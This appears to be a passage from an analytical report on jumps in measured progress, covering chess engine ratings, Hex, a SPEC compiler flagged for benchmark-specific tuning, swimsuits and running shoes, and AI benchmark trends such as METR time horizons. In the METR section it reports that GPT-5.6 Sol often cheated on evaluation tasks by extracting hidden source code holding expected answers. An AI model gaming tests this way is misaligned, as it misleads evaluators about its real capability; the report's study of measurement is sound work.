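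The SSDF had moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz Athlon computer to a 2.4 GHz machine with a Q6600 processor and eight times as much memory. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead from Rybka 2.3.1. Katja Grace noted in a 2013 report, quoted by AI Impacts, that two other rating lists also jumped at about that time, although neither had changed its hardware. The average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points, which is roughly how much larger the SSDF's jump was than the others.

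Later ratings help to separate the two causes, because the SSDF kept some programs on both machines. Sandin and Haworth (2019), in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-02*, give three of the four ratings needed for a full comparison:

| | Athlon | Q6600 | Gain from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 | 2922 | Not listed | |
| Deep Rybka 3 | 3071 | 3194 | 123 |
| Gain from the program | 149 | | |

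On these figures, the new program accounts for 149 points of the rise and the new machine for 123. Without the new machine, the record would have been about two years ahead of its trend instead of four. The machine's share includes some gain from software, since the Q6600 entry is for a 64-bit version of Deep Rybka 3 and the Athlon entry is not. The split could also be different if the new machine would have helped Rybka 2.3.1 more or less than it helped its successor.

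Other programs gained similar amounts from the same upgrade, but the next one, to a 3.6 GHz Ryzen 1800X, added less:

| Program | Upgrade | Old machine | New machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naum 4 | Athlon to Q6600 | 2996 | 3121 | 125 |
| Deep Fritz 8 | Athlon to Q6600 | 2781 | 2900 | 119 |
| Wasp 2.01 | Athlon to Q6600 | 2960 | 3065 | 105 |
| Wasp 2.01 | Q6600 to 1800X | 3065 | 3159 | 94 |
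| Komodo 11.01 | Q6600 to 1800X | 3333 | 3397 | 64 |
| Stockfish 9 | Q6600 to 1800X | 3446 | 3494 | 48 |
| Stockfish 8 | Q6600 to 1800X | 3418 | 3432 | 14 |

The eight programs that Sandin and Haworth list on both of the newer machines gained an average of 57 points, about one year of progress at the old rate. The individual figures are less certain. Stockfish 9, for example, had played only 200 games on the Q6600, so its rating there has a margin of error of about 50 points either way, as large as the gain. When the 1800X first appeared at the top of the year-end list, in 2017, the record rose by only 40 points, too little to stand out as a jump on the chart.

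The SSDF's upgrades also contributed to the trend itself. Up to the late 1990s, the machine at the top of the list changed every year or two, so the gains from hardware were small and looked like steady progress. The leading programs then ran on the Athlon from 2001 to 2007, while the record rose by only 38 points a year. The next upgrade added several years of hardware improvements at once.

The lead over the trend did not last. The SSDF kept the Q6600 for years, and at the end of 2013 the record was 3241, only 3 points higher than in 2008. The trend from before the jump would have reached about 3275. The new machine had provided a one-time gain, and better software took five years to raise the record further.

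### Search and training in Hex

Testers can measure the effect of extra computation more precisely in board games, because the program can use any amount of it. Jones (2021) did this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* for Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a method that trains a neural network by having it play against itself. The network suggests good moves, and a search then explores how the game might continue before the program chooses a move. The program plays better with this search than with the network alone.

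Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 copies during training. He rated them by having every copy play every other copy 1,024 times. In the range where extra training still helped, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice as much compute as its opponent won roughly two games in three.

He then varied the size of the search from 1 position to 512 without retraining the networks. On the 9×9 board, larger searches made the same network much stronger, until it approached perfect play. Jones found that a program with a tenth of the training could reach the same strength by using about 15 times as much search.

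Combining the two rates gives a rough value for faster hardware. If 15 times as much search is worth 500 points, each doubling is worth

500 ÷ log₂(15) ≈ 128 points

Under a fixed time limit, a chip twice as fast would therefore give the program an expected score of about 68% against itself on the old chip. The estimate applies only to Hex, and only below perfect play, because more search cannot improve perfect play.

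Jones found no level of compute at which strength suddenly jumped, though he had wondered whether the network might learn a key idea all at once. Strength rose smoothly with more training and, for a given amount of training, fell smoothly as the board grew. He cautions that this may be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. In a game like this, a chart of records would jump only if someone increased the compute in a large step, as the SSDF did when it replaced a seven-year-old machine.

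Search also explains why faster hardware reliably helps game programs. Given more time, a chess program examines more positions, and it has an explicit rule for comparing them. A language model, by contrast, can stop before its budget runs out or keep producing the same wrong answer.

### The compiler that knew the test

Processor benchmarks have a different problem, because engineers can tune the software around a chip to suit the test. SPEC, an organisation that publishes standard performance tests, distributes its SPEC CPU 2017 benchmark as source code for a set of ordinary programs. Before running them, the tester has to use a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for the processor. A better compiler produces faster instructions, so a SPEC score reflects both the chip and the compiler, much as an AI score reflects both the model and the harness.

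In February 2024 SPEC added a warning to many results that used an Intel compiler. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported the change that week. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number at over 2,600 and identified the compiler as Intel's oneAPI DPC++/C++.

The warning concerns one program in the suite, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC (2023) explains on one of the affected result pages that the compiler used advance knowledge of the program's code and data to make a change with "narrow applicability". SPEC's rules are meant to encourage optimisations that help many programs.

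The warning does not describe the change in detail, but it distinguishes normal compiler optimisations from those built around one known program. A normal optimisation looks for a pattern that occurs in many programs, such as a calculation repeated inside a loop, and replaces it with something faster. An optimisation built around one program can assume, for example, that certain data always arrive in a certain form. If another program's data look different, the same change would be unsafe or useless. The gain was an artefact of the test because the benchmark program ran faster but a customer's own software would not.

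SPEC's overall score for the ten integer programs is a geometric mean, which limits how much one program can raise it. Making one program 50% faster multiplies the score by 1.5^(1/10), an increase of about 4%. Doubling the program's speed would raise the score by about 7%. An increase of a few per cent can still reverse the order of two competing processors.

SPEC left the old results in its database for historical reference but stopped publishing new ones that use the optimisation. A chart that includes the old results therefore has a small artificial rise. It may also have an artificial fall afterwards, because a slightly better chip tested with an acceptable compiler could score below its predecessor.

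A tester can check for this kind of artefact by trying the new software on programs that its developers have not seen. Repeating the original test would not reveal it, because the optimised program runs faster every time. The same check works for an AI harness built around one benchmark, because instructions written for particular test questions should help only on those questions, while retaining a model's earlier reasoning should help on many long tasks.

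### What would a new chip do to a language model's score?

Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Anthropic documents a case in which new chips alone caused a large, lasting jump in a language model's benchmark score. The large swings Yuan and colleagues measured were on a 30-problem test and went in both directions. The 6-point gain on Terminal-Bench came from relaxing resource limits on the machines that ran the agent's commands, not from the chips that ran the model.

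The direct effects of faster hardware are probably small. If a benchmark limits the number of tokens, a faster chip produces the same number of tokens sooner, and only rounding can change the answers. If the benchmark limits time, a chip that is twice as fast lets the model write up to twice as many tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that FrontierMath scores rose by an average of roughly 12 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, doubling the speed would add about 3.6 points, and gaining 12 points would require a chip ten times as fast. Runs that already end before the deadline would gain nothing.

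Faster chips can have much larger indirect effects on scores, because they make it cheaper to train bigger models and to run existing ones with larger token budgets. The immediate cause of any resulting jump is the bigger model or the larger token budget.

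## What happened in sport when the equipment changed?

Sport has decades of results from before and after changes in equipment. Occasionally a governing body has later banned the new equipment, which lets researchers check whether results then got worse. Swimming is the best-documented example.

### Three generations of swimsuits

In the 1990s, top male swimmers raced in small briefs because they believed fabric created more drag than skin. In November 1999 the sport's international federation, FINA, approved the Fastskin, a tight full-body suit from the manufacturer Speedo that compressed the muscles and helped swimmers hold a streamlined position. *Swimming's Flip Turn*, Spurrell's legal study of the suits, reports that swimmers wearing the Fastskin won 83% of the medals at the 2000 Olympics and set 13 of the 15 new world records. These results are weak evidence of the suit's effect, because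 Speedo sponsored some of the strongest teams.

Speedo released its next major design, the LZR Racer, in February 2008. The suit combined woven fabric with panels of polyurethane, a water-repellent plastic. It trapped small pockets of air, which probably helped swimmers float. Many swimmers broke contracts with other manufacturers to wear it, and swimmers wearing it set 23 of the 25 new world records at that year's Olympics. Rival companies soon produced even faster suits made entirely of polyurethane. In 2009 Paul Biedermann wore one when he beat Michael Phelps's world record for the 200 metres freestyle by 0.96 seconds. Biedermann had improved his own time by four seconds in a year.

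Swimmers set 43 world records at the 2009 world championships in Rome. *Is the athlete or the equipment?* (2011) counts new records in 32 of the 40 events, so some records must have been broken more than once. The next-highest total for one meeting was 29, at the 1976 Olympics, where swimmers first wore goggles.

Just before the racing in Rome, FINA's members voted by 168 to 6 to restrict the suits. From 1 January 2010, men's suits could cover only the area from navel to knee and women's from shoulder to knee, and all suits had to be made of textile. FINA left the existing records in place. Nobody broke a world record in a 50-metre pool in 2010, and one sports engineer predicted that some records could last for decades. Swimmers later broke records again, including at the 2024 Olympics.

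### How much faster did the suits make swimmers?

The number of records is a poor measure of speed, because a record counts once whether it falls by a hundredth of a second or by a whole second. *Technology & swimming* instead used the best time each year for each of the world's top ten swimmers in 34 events, or 6,790 results from 1990 to 2009. It found sudden improvements in 2000, 2008 and 2009, one for each generation of suit. Together, these improved performances by more than 2% for both men and women. Berthelot, Sedeaud and colleagues (2015), in *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?*, put the average gain from the three generations at 3% and report that performances declined after the ban.

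Berthelot and colleagues describe progress in swimming of about 1% over each four-year Olympic cycle, so the 3% gain from the suits equals roughly 12 years of progress. Part of that 1% comes from athletes peaking for the Games, so lasting progress may have been slower and the gain equal to even more years. *The controversy of sports technology* (Dyer, 2015) cites separate estimates of 0.9–1.4% for the suits of 2000 and 1.5–3% for those of 2008, which at the same rate equal about 4 to 6 years and 6 to 12 years. Only the top of the 2008 range would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump.

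*Analyses of elite swimming performances and their respective between-gender differences over time* (Johnson, Edmonds and colleagues, 2009) found no sign of the earliest gain. The study fitted smooth curves to US records or yearly best times in 12 events from 1962 to 2007. Progress was slowing in nearly every event, and the suits of the 2000s made no visible difference. The data cover the Fastskin and its updates but end before the LZR Racer and the all-polyurethane suits. The analysis also can't rule out a gain of about 1% in 2000, because a curve through 46 years of results can bend slightly to follow a step that small.

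It is also unclear how the suits worked. Dyer cites researchers who suspected that the benefit was mainly psychological. The fall after the ban doesn't settle the question, because swimmers may have lost confidence when they lost the suits. Independent tests found that suits could reduce drag by up to 35%. But if drag rises with the square of speed and a swimmer's power stays the same, a 35% reduction should raise speed by about 15%. That is five times the average gain in races, so a laboratory result for one part of a performance can be a poor predictor of the whole performance.

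Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking, and other Properties, of Elite Swimmers using Extreme Value Theory*, built the suit years into a statistical model. They used each swimmer's best time between 2001 and 2018 and kept the 200 fastest swimmers in each event. Their model describes how often swimmers beat a demanding standard and by how much. For those who beat it,

chance of beating it by more than y = (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1 ÷ ξ)

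Here σ sets the scale of the margins and ξ sets the shape of the curve. If ξ is negative, no margin can exceed −σ ÷ ξ, which implies a fastest possible time. The model accounts for the date of each swim and the suit rules at the time, so it can estimate what a time from 2009 would have been without the suit.

In the men's 100 metres butterfly, which Spearing and colleagues describe as typical, the number of swims in the top 200 jumped in 2008 and 2009. A jump across so many swimmers is better evidence of an equipment effect than a single record, which may come from one exceptional athlete. The slower rise over the whole period is harder to interpret because the database includes only major competitions in some of the early years.

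### Clap skates and the performance index

On a traditional speed skate, the blade is fixed to the boot at both ends. A clap skate has a hinge under the front of the foot, so the skater's heel can lift while the blade stays flat on the ice. This lets the skater push for longer before the blade leaves the ice.

Foster (2012), in *Modelling the effect of technology on elite sport*, attributes an average improvement of 30% in speed skating to technology, mostly to clap skates. This does not mean that skaters became 30% faster. Foster uses a performance index that makes different sports easier to compare. For races, it is

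index = (time in 1948 ÷ current time)²

The index squares the time ratio because the energy needed to overcome drag over a fixed distance rises with the square of speed. Cutting the skater's time by about 12% raises the index 30% above its 1948 level. Once the index has doubled, a further cut of only about 7% adds another 30 points. A 3% cut in a swimmer's time from the 1948 level raises the index by about 6%.

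Foster models the arrival of skin suits in speed skating as a sudden step and the spread of clap skates as a gradual change. He uses a step when all the top athletes adopt a technology within a year, so by his account the switch to clap skates took longer.

Dyer cites a higher estimate, that technology produced half of the progress in speed-skating records. In the women's 3,000 metres, Foster's index rose by 138% after 1948, so an average technology effect of 30 points would be about a fifth of that rise. The estimates may differ because Foster credits technology only with changes that he can date. If ice and clothing improve a little every year, those gains are part of the underlying trend in his model.

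### Steps, gradual uptake and decline

Foster collected results for 38 events in running, field athletics, swimming and speed skating from 1948 to 2010. For most events he averaged the top 25 performances each year, though for swimming he had only the top three for the early decades. He then fitted a smooth curve to the index:

index = L − e^(−a − bt)

Here t is the date and L is the limit that performance approaches. The constants a and b determine how far below the limit the curve starts and how quickly it flattens. The curve represents all gradual improvement, such as that from better training, better nutrition and more people competing.

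Foster added further terms for changes with known dates. A step applies in full from one year to the next. A gradual uptake grows linearly from the year when athletes start using a technology until all the leading athletes have it, then stays constant. A decline, which Foster used for the effect of better drug testing, shrinks an earlier gain linearly to zero.

In this invented example, the index would rise 1 point a year without any change in equipment. The new equipment arrives in year 3 and eventually adds 6 points.

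| Year | No new equipment | Step | Gradual uptake | Uptake, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 3 | 103 | 109 | 105 | 105 |
| 4 | 104 | 110 | 108 | 108 |
| 5 | 105 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 6 | 106 | 112 | 112 | 110 |
| 7 | 107 | 113 | 113 | 109 |
| 8 | 108 | 114 | 114 | 108 |

All three versions with new equipment reach 111 in year 5. Someone who saw only the gradual uptake version, and only up to that year, would conclude that progress had tripled to 3 points a year. In year 6 progress returns to 1 point a year, which shows that the faster growth was a level shift spread over three years. During the decline, the index falls by a point a year even though the athletes' underlying performance is still improving.

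It may not be possible to tell from real data whether a change was sudden or gradual. Foster modelled six decades of results in the women's 100 metres, with a gradual rise from drug use between 1968 and 1988, and tried two ways of ending that rise. The version with a sudden drop in 1989 explained 98.6% of the variation in the index, and the version with a gradual decline until 1999 explained 98.3%.

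A model can fit the results well without identifying what caused an improvement. Foster's model also includes a step in 2008 for what he calls the "Usain Bolt effect", after the Jamaican sprinter. If a new shoe had appeared that year, the same step could have appeared to measure the shoe's effect. Foster therefore took the dates of possible changes from the history of each sport before fitting the model.

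Foster's terms change the level of performance but not the underlying curve or its limit. Berthelot (2013), in *The phenotypic expansion and its boundaries*, instead divides the history of world records into periods and fits a separate curve to each, so a new technology or drug can change both the rate of progress and its limit. Berthelot applied this method to 3,263 records in 147 Olympic events and projected that half would reach their limits by 2027. He notes that the projection holds only while conditions stay the same, since a new technology could begin another period of improvement.

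### Separate records for different bicycles

Cycling's hour record is the greatest distance a rider has covered in an hour. Berthelot and colleagues give a best of 51.1 kilometres under the rules of the UCI, the sport's governing body, and 91.6 kilometres for riders lying back in streamlined machines. A separate organisation, the International Human Powered Vehicle Association, keeps the record for the streamlined machines.

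The second distance is 79% greater, although human legs supply all the power in both cases. If air resistance were the only obstacle, a rider would need almost six times as much power to cover 91.6 kilometres in an hour on the UCI bicycle. A chart that combined the two records would show a large jump even if the riders had not improved. Keeping separate records avoids this problem, and ARC Prize does the same in AI by reporting separate results for its two harnesses.

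### Were Nike's running shoes exceptional?

Nike's Vaporfly, a running shoe introduced in about 2016, combines a soft, springy foam with a stiff carbon-fibre plate. In a laboratory study, it reduced the energy runners used by an average of 4%. Researchers have estimated that this could raise speed at marathon world-record pace by about 2.6% to 3.4%.

Dyer (2020), in *A Pragmatic Approach to Resolving Technological Unfairness*, compared records set after 2016 with earlier ones. He used almost the same index as Foster but measured each record against the one before it. The largest improvement after 2016 was 2.1% in the men's marathon, which ranked 14th of 38, and 2.0% in the women's, which ranked 21st of 30. The index squares the ratio of the times, so each improvement cut the time by only about 1%. Dyer concluded that the shoes had not produced a historically unusual improvement.

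That conclusion depends on how the records are compared. Dyer considers each new record separately, and his list includes the early decades of the marathon, when records often fell by large amounts. Spurrell compares whole periods. In the decade before 2016, the men's record fell by 1 minute 29 seconds and the women's did not fall at all. Since then, the men's record has fallen by 2 minutes 22 seconds (about 2%) and the women's by 3 minutes 32 seconds (about 2.6%).

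These totals reflect better runners and pacing as well as shoes, and some of the improvement came after Dyer's article. They still suggest that progress sped up after the shoes arrived, even though no single record stood out. A search for one large jump can miss a gain spread over several records.

### When the stopwatch changed

Better timing also made runners appear slower. Until the 1970s, officials timed many races by hand. They had to react to the gun, so they started their watches slightly late and recorded times that were too short. Automatic timing removed this delay and made the recorded times longer.

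In Foster's data, the top 25 men's times for the 100 metres averaged 10.06 seconds in 1972, with hand timing, and 10.24 seconds in 1976, with automatic timing. The best sprinters seemed to have slowed by 0.18 seconds. Foster corrects for the change by adding 0.24 seconds to the hand-timed results, which makes the 1972 average 10.30 seconds and implies that the sprinters had improved by 0.06 seconds. He leaves out 1973 and 1974 because their results mix the two methods.

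The 0.24-second correction cancels 16 years of progress on the chart, because the hand-timed average fell by only 0.36 seconds between 1948 and 1972, or 0.015 seconds a year. Across all the running events, Foster puts the average effect of technology at −1.1% on his index, and attributes it to automatic timing. The effect is much larger in the 100 metres, at about −4.6%, because a quarter of a second is a larger share of a short race. A change to an AI benchmark's scoring rule can distort a trend in the same way. Testers can regrade old answers, though, while a race from 1972 can't be retimed without a suitable recording.

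### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

FINA's ban was a natural experiment, because it changed the equipment for every swimmer on the same day. But it did not restore the conditions of 1999, since the new rules still allowed tight suits that covered less of the body. The swimmers had also aged and trained, and new ones had joined. An AI tester can run the same model in the old and new set-ups on the same day, which is a much cleaner comparison. Sport is more useful for studying the years after an equipment change, because its results go back much further.

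The swimsuits and running shoes improved performance by only a few per cent, partly because the athlete still did nearly all the work and the rules limited the design. Equipment can have a much larger effect when athletes have a freer choice of machine, as in cycling's hour record. AI harnesses often have few design restrictions, and they can take over part of the task, as the original ComtradeBench harness did.

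The largest difference between the two fields is that a swimming time is a physical quantity, whereas most benchmark scores count how many tasks a model completes. Counting how many swimmers beat a fixed time would make the effect of a suit look much larger. Suppose times in a 100-metre race follow a normal distribution with an average of 50 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. About 2% of swimmers would finish in under 48 seconds. If a new suit cut every time by 3%, the average would fall to 48.5 seconds and about 30% would beat 48 seconds, an increase of 28 percentage points.

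## Do these jumps show up in long-run AI trends?

New swimsuits show up as sudden changes in decades of yearly swimming results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a similar break in AI progress. On three of four measures, models that reason before answering started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast.

### Four measures and eight curves

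Epoch AI's researchers used data from about 2023 onwards on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time
- an index of maths ability, built from models' answers to individual questions
- a similar index for WeirdML V2, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

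They fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third could bend at most once, at a date that the fitting software selected. The other five steepen over time, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

The researchers judged each curve by its forecasts, because a flexible curve can fit past results well and still predict badly. They fitted the curve to the earliest results, starting with at least four or five, and measured how far its predictions were from the actual results over the next six months. Then they added the next result and repeated the process.

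The pair of lines gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index, with both a shift in level and a change in slope between them.

The evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular curve. The acceleration appeared whether the researchers counted only record-setting models or all the main releases. But several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI gives no precise growth rate. Even curves with similar six-month forecasts can differ enormously over five years.

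The three results also overlap, because the ECI includes METR's time horizons and several of the maths benchmarks. The pair of lines relies on the label "reasoning model", which forecasters could not have used in June 2024, the earliest cut-off in the ECI test. OpenAI had not yet released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in METR's series.

### Why inference compute can't take all the credit

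Within a few months, developers began using much more inference compute, doing more reinforcement learning after the original training, and releasing models that write out their reasoning. These changes mostly occurred in the same models, so Epoch AI's two lines can't show how much each one contributed.

OpenAI's results for o1 suggest that the extra compute was useful only with the training. The AI Security Institute's experiment with larger token budgets can't resolve this for the long-run trend, because its main comparison began with models from May 2025, well after the break in that trend.

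On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions as restricted as WeirdML's. The restrictions could also stop a model from using extra compute, because it can't run tools or keep trying. Or there may be a break that the data are too sparse to show, since they include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

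METR's set-up also changed slightly at the break in its series. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR modified its usual harness for o1 and o1-preview. There is no sign that this had a large effect, but the first reasoning models therefore differed from their predecessors in harness as well as training.

The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks, because the three measures that show it focus on programming and maths, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

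### Two S-curves and a predicted slowdown

If reasoning is a single new technology, its gains could run out. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit such a slowdown about as well as they fit continued exponential growth. Their model splits the time horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is the ability a model has without reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models that do not reason. Each follows an S-curve over time, and the two constants set their weights. The parts multiply because reasoning does little for a weak model. When one part levels off as the other starts to rise quickly, their product can look like steady exponential growth until the last S-curve flattens.

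Ge and colleagues fitted the model to 15 record-setting AI models, the latest from November 2025. They estimate that base ability passed the midpoint of its S-curve in November 2024 and that reasoning will do so in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it.

Ge and colleagues also fitted one plain S-curve to the same horizons. It had the smallest error of all their curves, with a midpoint in June 2025. The comparison favours the S-curve because they measured errors in the horizon, which gives most of the weight to the latest models. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts equally for a one-minute and a one-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more adjustable constants, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.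 Their stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The plain S-curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here was around June 2025. METR's estimates for models released around then were 94 and 109 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. In February 2026, less than two weeks after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a corrected estimate of 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks since the earlier estimates, but this raised GPT-5's estimate by only 55%. Even after METR adjusts for errors in the human times and drops all the public tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 is above five hours.

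### What has happened since July 2026?

Later results are needed to test the two-part forecast, and those published by November 2026 show no general plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that models are progressing fast on work related to AI research and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. METR's updated time-horizon chart includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

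A separate METR investigation found that progress at Anthropic had sped up again. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. This does not rule out larger inference budgets as a contributing cause.

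Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes three caveats: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

The choice of models affects whether this acceleration looks like a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes a faster rate look more likely and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

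In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This supports a slower trend on messy work, but not a plateau.

On tasks that software can check, the evidence so far counts against the slowdown Ge and colleagues projected. But it covers only a few months, and METR's newer tasks differ from those used for the forecast. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that another breakthrough could keep growth going. If AI-assisted research counts as a breakthrough, a third S-curve could explain the latest results, but adding a curve whenever growth continues would make the theory impossible to refute.

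### How an index can hide or create a jump

The ECI estimates each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, using the S-shaped formula that Ho and colleagues developed. Epoch AI's documentation lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. To capture the best a model can do, Epoch AI uses the model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and inference provider. A score gain from a better setting therefore raises the model's estimated capability just as a gain from better training would.

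The index moves more when the new set-up affects more benchmarks. Suppose a model scores about 50% on ten benchmarks, all with a slope of 1. If a new set-up adds 1 logit on one of them, the capability estimate rises by roughly 0.1 units, or about two months of progress at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues found. If it adds 1 logit on all ten, the estimate rises by 1 unit, or nearly two years of progress.

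The ECI, Epoch AI's index, also leaves out jumps on benchmarks it does not include. For example, GPT-6 Astra gained 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a different harness, but ARC-AGI-3 is not part of the index.

Taking the highest score can also change the date of a jump. If a tester finds a better setting for an existing model, the index raises that model's value at its original release date. If only new models get the better setting, the gain appears at their release and looks like progress in the models themselves. Newer models may also have more settings to choose from, which would increase the upward bias from picking the best of several noisy scores.

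Epoch AI does correct for some changes in the tests. It found errors in 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, so it treats 57% as the highest possible score there. A raw score of 40% counts as 70%. Without this correction, higher scores on the repaired version would look like a jump in maths ability.

Ho and colleagues suggest using the capability scores as an early warning of faster AI progress. In simulations, their method reliably detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. But they simulated only a single, abrupt change in the rate, and a series of harness improvements could trigger the same warning.

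### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon comes from one organisation's own tests, which makes changes in method easier to trace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies on estimates. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

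chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steep the curve is. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone.

METR picks a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of tasks, so the time horizon reflects both the model and the harness. The choice seems to matter little among competent harnesses. In a February comparison, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of resamples of the data. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's own Triframe harness in only 14.5% of resamples. Neither difference was significant. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code, from 8 to 32 million, barely changed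 its horizon. On CORE-Bench, however, switching from a different harness to Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score.

The choice of tasks had a larger effect. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and changed the software that runs them. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days without any change in the models. On the new tasks, the old and new software produced almost the same horizons for three models, so most of the difference came from the tasks and from chance. *How to game the METR plot* had already noted that only 14 tasks in the old suite took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving.

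In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every model's curve too flat. This lowered the estimated time horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which exaggerated growth. The correction cut recent estimates by up to 20%.

Failing easy tasks can raise a model's time horizon, because it flattens the curve and pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR (2026) shows this with Opus 4.6, which sometimes fails very easy tasks. When METR's researcher replaced all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

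By far the largest effect came from the scoring rule in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust and regards any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks as unreliable.

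The table converts these effects into months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

| Change in method | Effect on the 50% horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected curve fitting, recent models | Up to −20% | 1.4 months |
| Adjustment for errors in human times, leading models | About −30% | 2.2 months |
| Other reasonable curves, recent models | Up to −35% | 2.7 months |
| Private tasks only, Opus 4.6 | −40% | 3.2 months |
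| Cheating left out instead of failed, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 times as long | 11.4 months |
| Cheating counted as success, GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 24 times as long | About 20 months or more |

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on its other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to assess one model, but because the judgment relied on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that the trend continued.

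The slope of the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human times. Taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the whole line shifts but its slope stays the same. The analysis does not cover errors that grow with task length, and the change of tasks in January shows that other choices can change the slope.

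The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's current tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025. Leading models moved through most of the easier range in the same months that reasoning models arrived, so the jump in METR's series may overstate the gain in ability. This unevenness can't explain the whole acceleration, because Epoch AI's maths index, which does not use human times, also shows a break.

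## How often do trends jump, and how have forecasters fared when they did?

Large jumps are uncommon in long records of technology, and researchers found most of the known cases by looking for them. Few AI forecasts are precise enough to check against a jump, and the two largest errors among those were underestimates.

### A search through 38 trends

AI Impacts began collecting cases of sudden technological progress to find out whether AI might advance in the same way. Its researchers took candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which they offered a bounty. They then looked for historical measurements for each candidate and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

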